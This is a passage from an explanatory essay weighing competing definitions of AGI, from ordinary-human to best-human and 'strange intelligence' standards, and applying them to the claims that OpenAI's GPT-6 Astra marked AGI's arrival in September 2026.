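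Raising the pass mark from the average human's score to the best human's would not satisfy Maudlin or Vannacci, because a lookup table could contain a genius's answers as easily as an ordinary person's.

### What people used the word for

The main argument for a high standard is about how people have used the term "AGI". One reader of the LessWrong essay reversed its title, replying that a definition is bad if it includes most humans.

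- For years before language models, people used "AGI" for systems that would transform or endanger the world.
- Most humans can't do the things that transform the world, and a small minority do them.
- A word should keep the meaning that its audience has learned.
- Therefore a system that only matches ordinary people is not AGI.

The commenter worries that people who have read for years that AGI could kill everyone will assume that a system called AGI is that dangerous.

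The essay's author replied that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's book on the subject is called *Superintelligence*, and the scenario *AI 2027* attributes human extinction to systems beyond AGI. The author also saw little reason to keep a muddled usage when people can easily say what they mean.

The early definitions support the author more than the commenter. According to Fortune (2025), Peter Voss, who helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s, says that he, Legg and Goertzel meant a system that could learn to do reliably any cognitive task that "a competent human can", which is a much lower standard than exceptional ability. Fortune adds that other researchers later raised the standard to the level of any human expert at all tasks. On the other hand, Gubrud's 1997 paper was about machines that could set off an arms race, and the philosophy blog post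 *Turing cycles* observes that people have often used "AGI" as if it meant superintelligence. The term has long been associated with high stakes, but much less with a requirement for exceptional ability.

Individual researchers' standards have also changed. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. He now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. Anyone who appeals to past usage of the term would therefore have to specify which year's usage they mean.

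The premise that only exceptional people change the world is only half true. A program that did an ordinary office worker's job could run in a million copies. At 168 hours a week against a person's 40, they would do the work of 4.2 million people, which would change the world without any brilliant ideas. The industrial revolution came largely from machines that did ordinary work cheaply. Discovery is different, since a million people who can't follow a proof won't find it by working together. People who fear mass unemployment therefore have good reason to watch for a machine at the typical person's level, but those waiting for new physics should watch for one at the level of the best.

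### What human minds can do

Another argument for a high standard is based on what humanity as a whole has done rather than on what individuals can do. All human brains have much the same design, and people with such brains invented chess, physics and the airliner. If general intelligence is a property of that design, a machine that has it should be able to do what people have done, including their most remarkable work.

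This argument is often linked to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose own statements support parts of it. He has defined AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (2024 article, quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). In a December 2025 exchange described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he wrote that it was amazing humans "could have invented chess in the first place", along with everything from science to 747s, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

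But Hassabis made that remark to defend the claim that human brains are general, not to set a standard for machines, and his definition leaves open whether "humans" means one person or all people. His timeline is the clearest sign that he has a high standard in mind. In January 2026, when models had already reached expert level in several fields, he said "genuine human-level AGI" was five to ten years away, according to Fortune (2026).

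The weak step in the argument is the move from what humanity has done to what a single mind should be able to do. Thousands of engineers designed the 747, using mathematics and metallurgy that other people had built up over centuries, and most people could not have made any of the key discoveries even with the best education. A single system should be compared with one person, by what it can learn. Comparing machines with all of humanity would be fair only if a large population of them had a long time, shared records and their own institutions.

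Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, avoids the choice by using a separate term for each level. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human thinking, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond both. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and expected full AGI three to six years later.

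Legg's minimal AGI is more demanding than its name suggests. Suppose a list contains 1,000 tasks, each of which nine in ten adults can do. Adults would then fail 100 tasks on average, and because individual skills correlate only loosely, very few people would pass all 1,000. Legg's proposed test is stricter still. After a system passes a full set of typical human tasks, teams of people with access to every detail of it would spend months looking for something it can't do. The system would reach the goal only if they found nothing, a standard hardly any human would meet.

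Some critics still consider this too easy. In a post on X, Legg described AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and said it was not far off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the three who replied to Chen and colleagues, called this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what he and Legg had publicly discussed the year before. Separate names don't prevent such disputes while people still use "AGI" without an adjective.

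### Are human beings general at all?

All these arguments assume that people have general intelligence and disagree about which people should set the standard. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected the assumption in the podcast interview that started the exchange with Hassabis. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that we feel general only because we can't see our own blind spots. His example was chess, at which he said humans "suck" because we don't have the memory to explore the enormous number of possible continuations that a good chess program does.

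Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any real system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything computable, much like a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

In their paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that even if brains could in theory handle every possible problem, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of those problems.

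Suppose a panel has ten on/off switches, and a hidden rule decides for each of the 1,024 settings whether a lamp lights up. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to learn it is to memorise every case, which a patient person could do. With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings. Going through them at one per second, without sleep, would take 34 years, and anyone who tried would forget the early cases before reaching the last. Hassabis is right that learning such a rule is possible in principle, but LeCun is right that no real person could do it. If the rule has a pattern, such as "the lamp lights when most switches are on", an ordinary person could work it out in an afternoon. Humans specialise in rules with patterns, and this is a very broad speciality because the world is full of such rules.

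Goldfeder and colleagues reject both the claim that an average educated adult is general and the claim that humanity is general because people can specialise in anything. They argue against the first that the average adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Against the second, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that no definition based on human ability can be called general.

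This argument takes "general" to mean "universal", which it seldom does. A general practitioner, for example, does not treat every illness. Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as able to accomplish or quickly learn a wide range of things, which is what most researchers mean by general intelligence. Their proposed replacement for AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do things humans cannot. They sensibly suggest measuring progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. But their target is higher than the best-human standard, still uses humans as the yardstick, and requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

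Gopnik, who agrees with LeCun that there is no such thing as general intelligence, described AGI to Scientific American as little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

### Strange intelligence

The most developed case against any human pass mark is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They object to the picture of a single line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence, and they think "human level" fails as a point on that line for several reasons.

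Human ability is a shifting standard for general intelligence. People regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it. The standard is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a strength in one area against a weakness in another. One could give every type of task a weight and calculate a score for a system's intelligence, but another equally plausible set of weights would give a very different score. Finally, the standard is hard to justify. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard. People, too, depend on a narrow range of environments. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea, and we can't find our way by echolocation as dolphins do.

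Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, rather than as a position on a line. Intelligence is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. They call a mind "familiar" if it thinks and behaves as people do and "strange" if it doesn't, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence we have met so far. Strange minds will fail in strange ways. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. No human would do that, but people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to a machine. So neither one absurd mistake nor one brilliant result shows whether a system has general intelligence.

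They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. She argues that superintelligence might arrive before any strict AGI. People who wait for a humanlike machine before worrying may be unprepared.

Legg's test has a serious problem because a search for weak points will nearly always succeed against a strange intelligence, just as machines searching for weak points in humans would soon discover optical illusions.

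People's broad mental abilities correlate at about 0.5 to 0.65, so a single number summarises people better than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different human intellectual skills correlate poorly. But correlations among people can't show how a machine's abilities are related, so they don't justify a single human-level threshold for machines.

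Some comparisons also hold without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". If every reasonable way of weighting tasks gives the same answer, that answer isn't arbitrary. Comparisons are harder to settle when reasonable weightings disagree, as they do about the AI systems of late 2026, which can outdo almost every mathematician and still lose track of a long project.

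Although human performance is an arbitrary standard for minds in general, it is a reasonable one for judging whether a machine can do particular human jobs. An employer deciding whether software can run a payroll office, for example, doesn't need to test it on abilities found mainly in other animals, such as echolocation.

### Brockman and Huang

The launch of GPT-6 Astra tested these positions in practice. At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

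Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X without any such hedge. It was his second such announcement of the year, after one about the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra, and Huang's post promised another 400,000 chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that these business ties explain why he made the strongest claim but do not make it false. OpenAI's official launch posts did not use the term "AGI".

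Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The Next Web writes that Brockman used OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", but none of his quoted remarks contains it. That definition is also too vague to settle much. An expert interviewed by Information Age asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that the blogger M.G. Siegler quotes.

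Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman answered that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in written notes, as long as it can learn from you and adapt to your needs.

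By that criterion, the evidence for Astra is thin. It learned the rules of new games within a session, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that this learning "dies with the run". Forrester, a consultancy, still supports the claim. It published its own definition of AGI in August 2025, based on learning, collaborating and building tools, and judges that Astra barely meets the first of four stages. But that stage only requires a system to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would count as narrow AI under other definitions.

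The table applies the main standards to Astra as it was in September.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Baby AGI" in *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* | yes | earlier models already did |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | they counted the models of February 2026 |
| Forrester, first stage | just | limited learning, weak collaboration |
| Legg's minimal AGI | not shown | nobody had spent months searching for weak points |
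| Hendrycks and colleagues, full marks on every ability | no | no lasting memory of new experiences |
| OpenAI's charter, most economically valuable work | not shown | clients would accept about a fifth of its freelance projects |
| Legg's full AGI, or the best-human standard | no | far below the best humans at many tasks |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | no single answer | it depends on which goals and environments count |
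| LeCun | the question makes no sense | there is no general intelligence to reach |

(The freelance projects cover only part of the economy, so they are indirect evidence about the charter. Fortune (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as *all* economically valuable work, and that one-word change turns a hard standard into one that Astra clearly fails.)

The low standards support the claim that AGI exists, but not that it arrived with Astra. By the LessWrong essay's definition or Chen and colleagues' argument, it had arrived months or years earlier. The high standards support neither claim. To date AGI's arrival to September 2026, Brockman and Huang would need a standard that Astra meets and its predecessors fail.

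Astra is one candidate for AGI. It did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the games, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet. Brockman said in the Stratechery interview that OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one.
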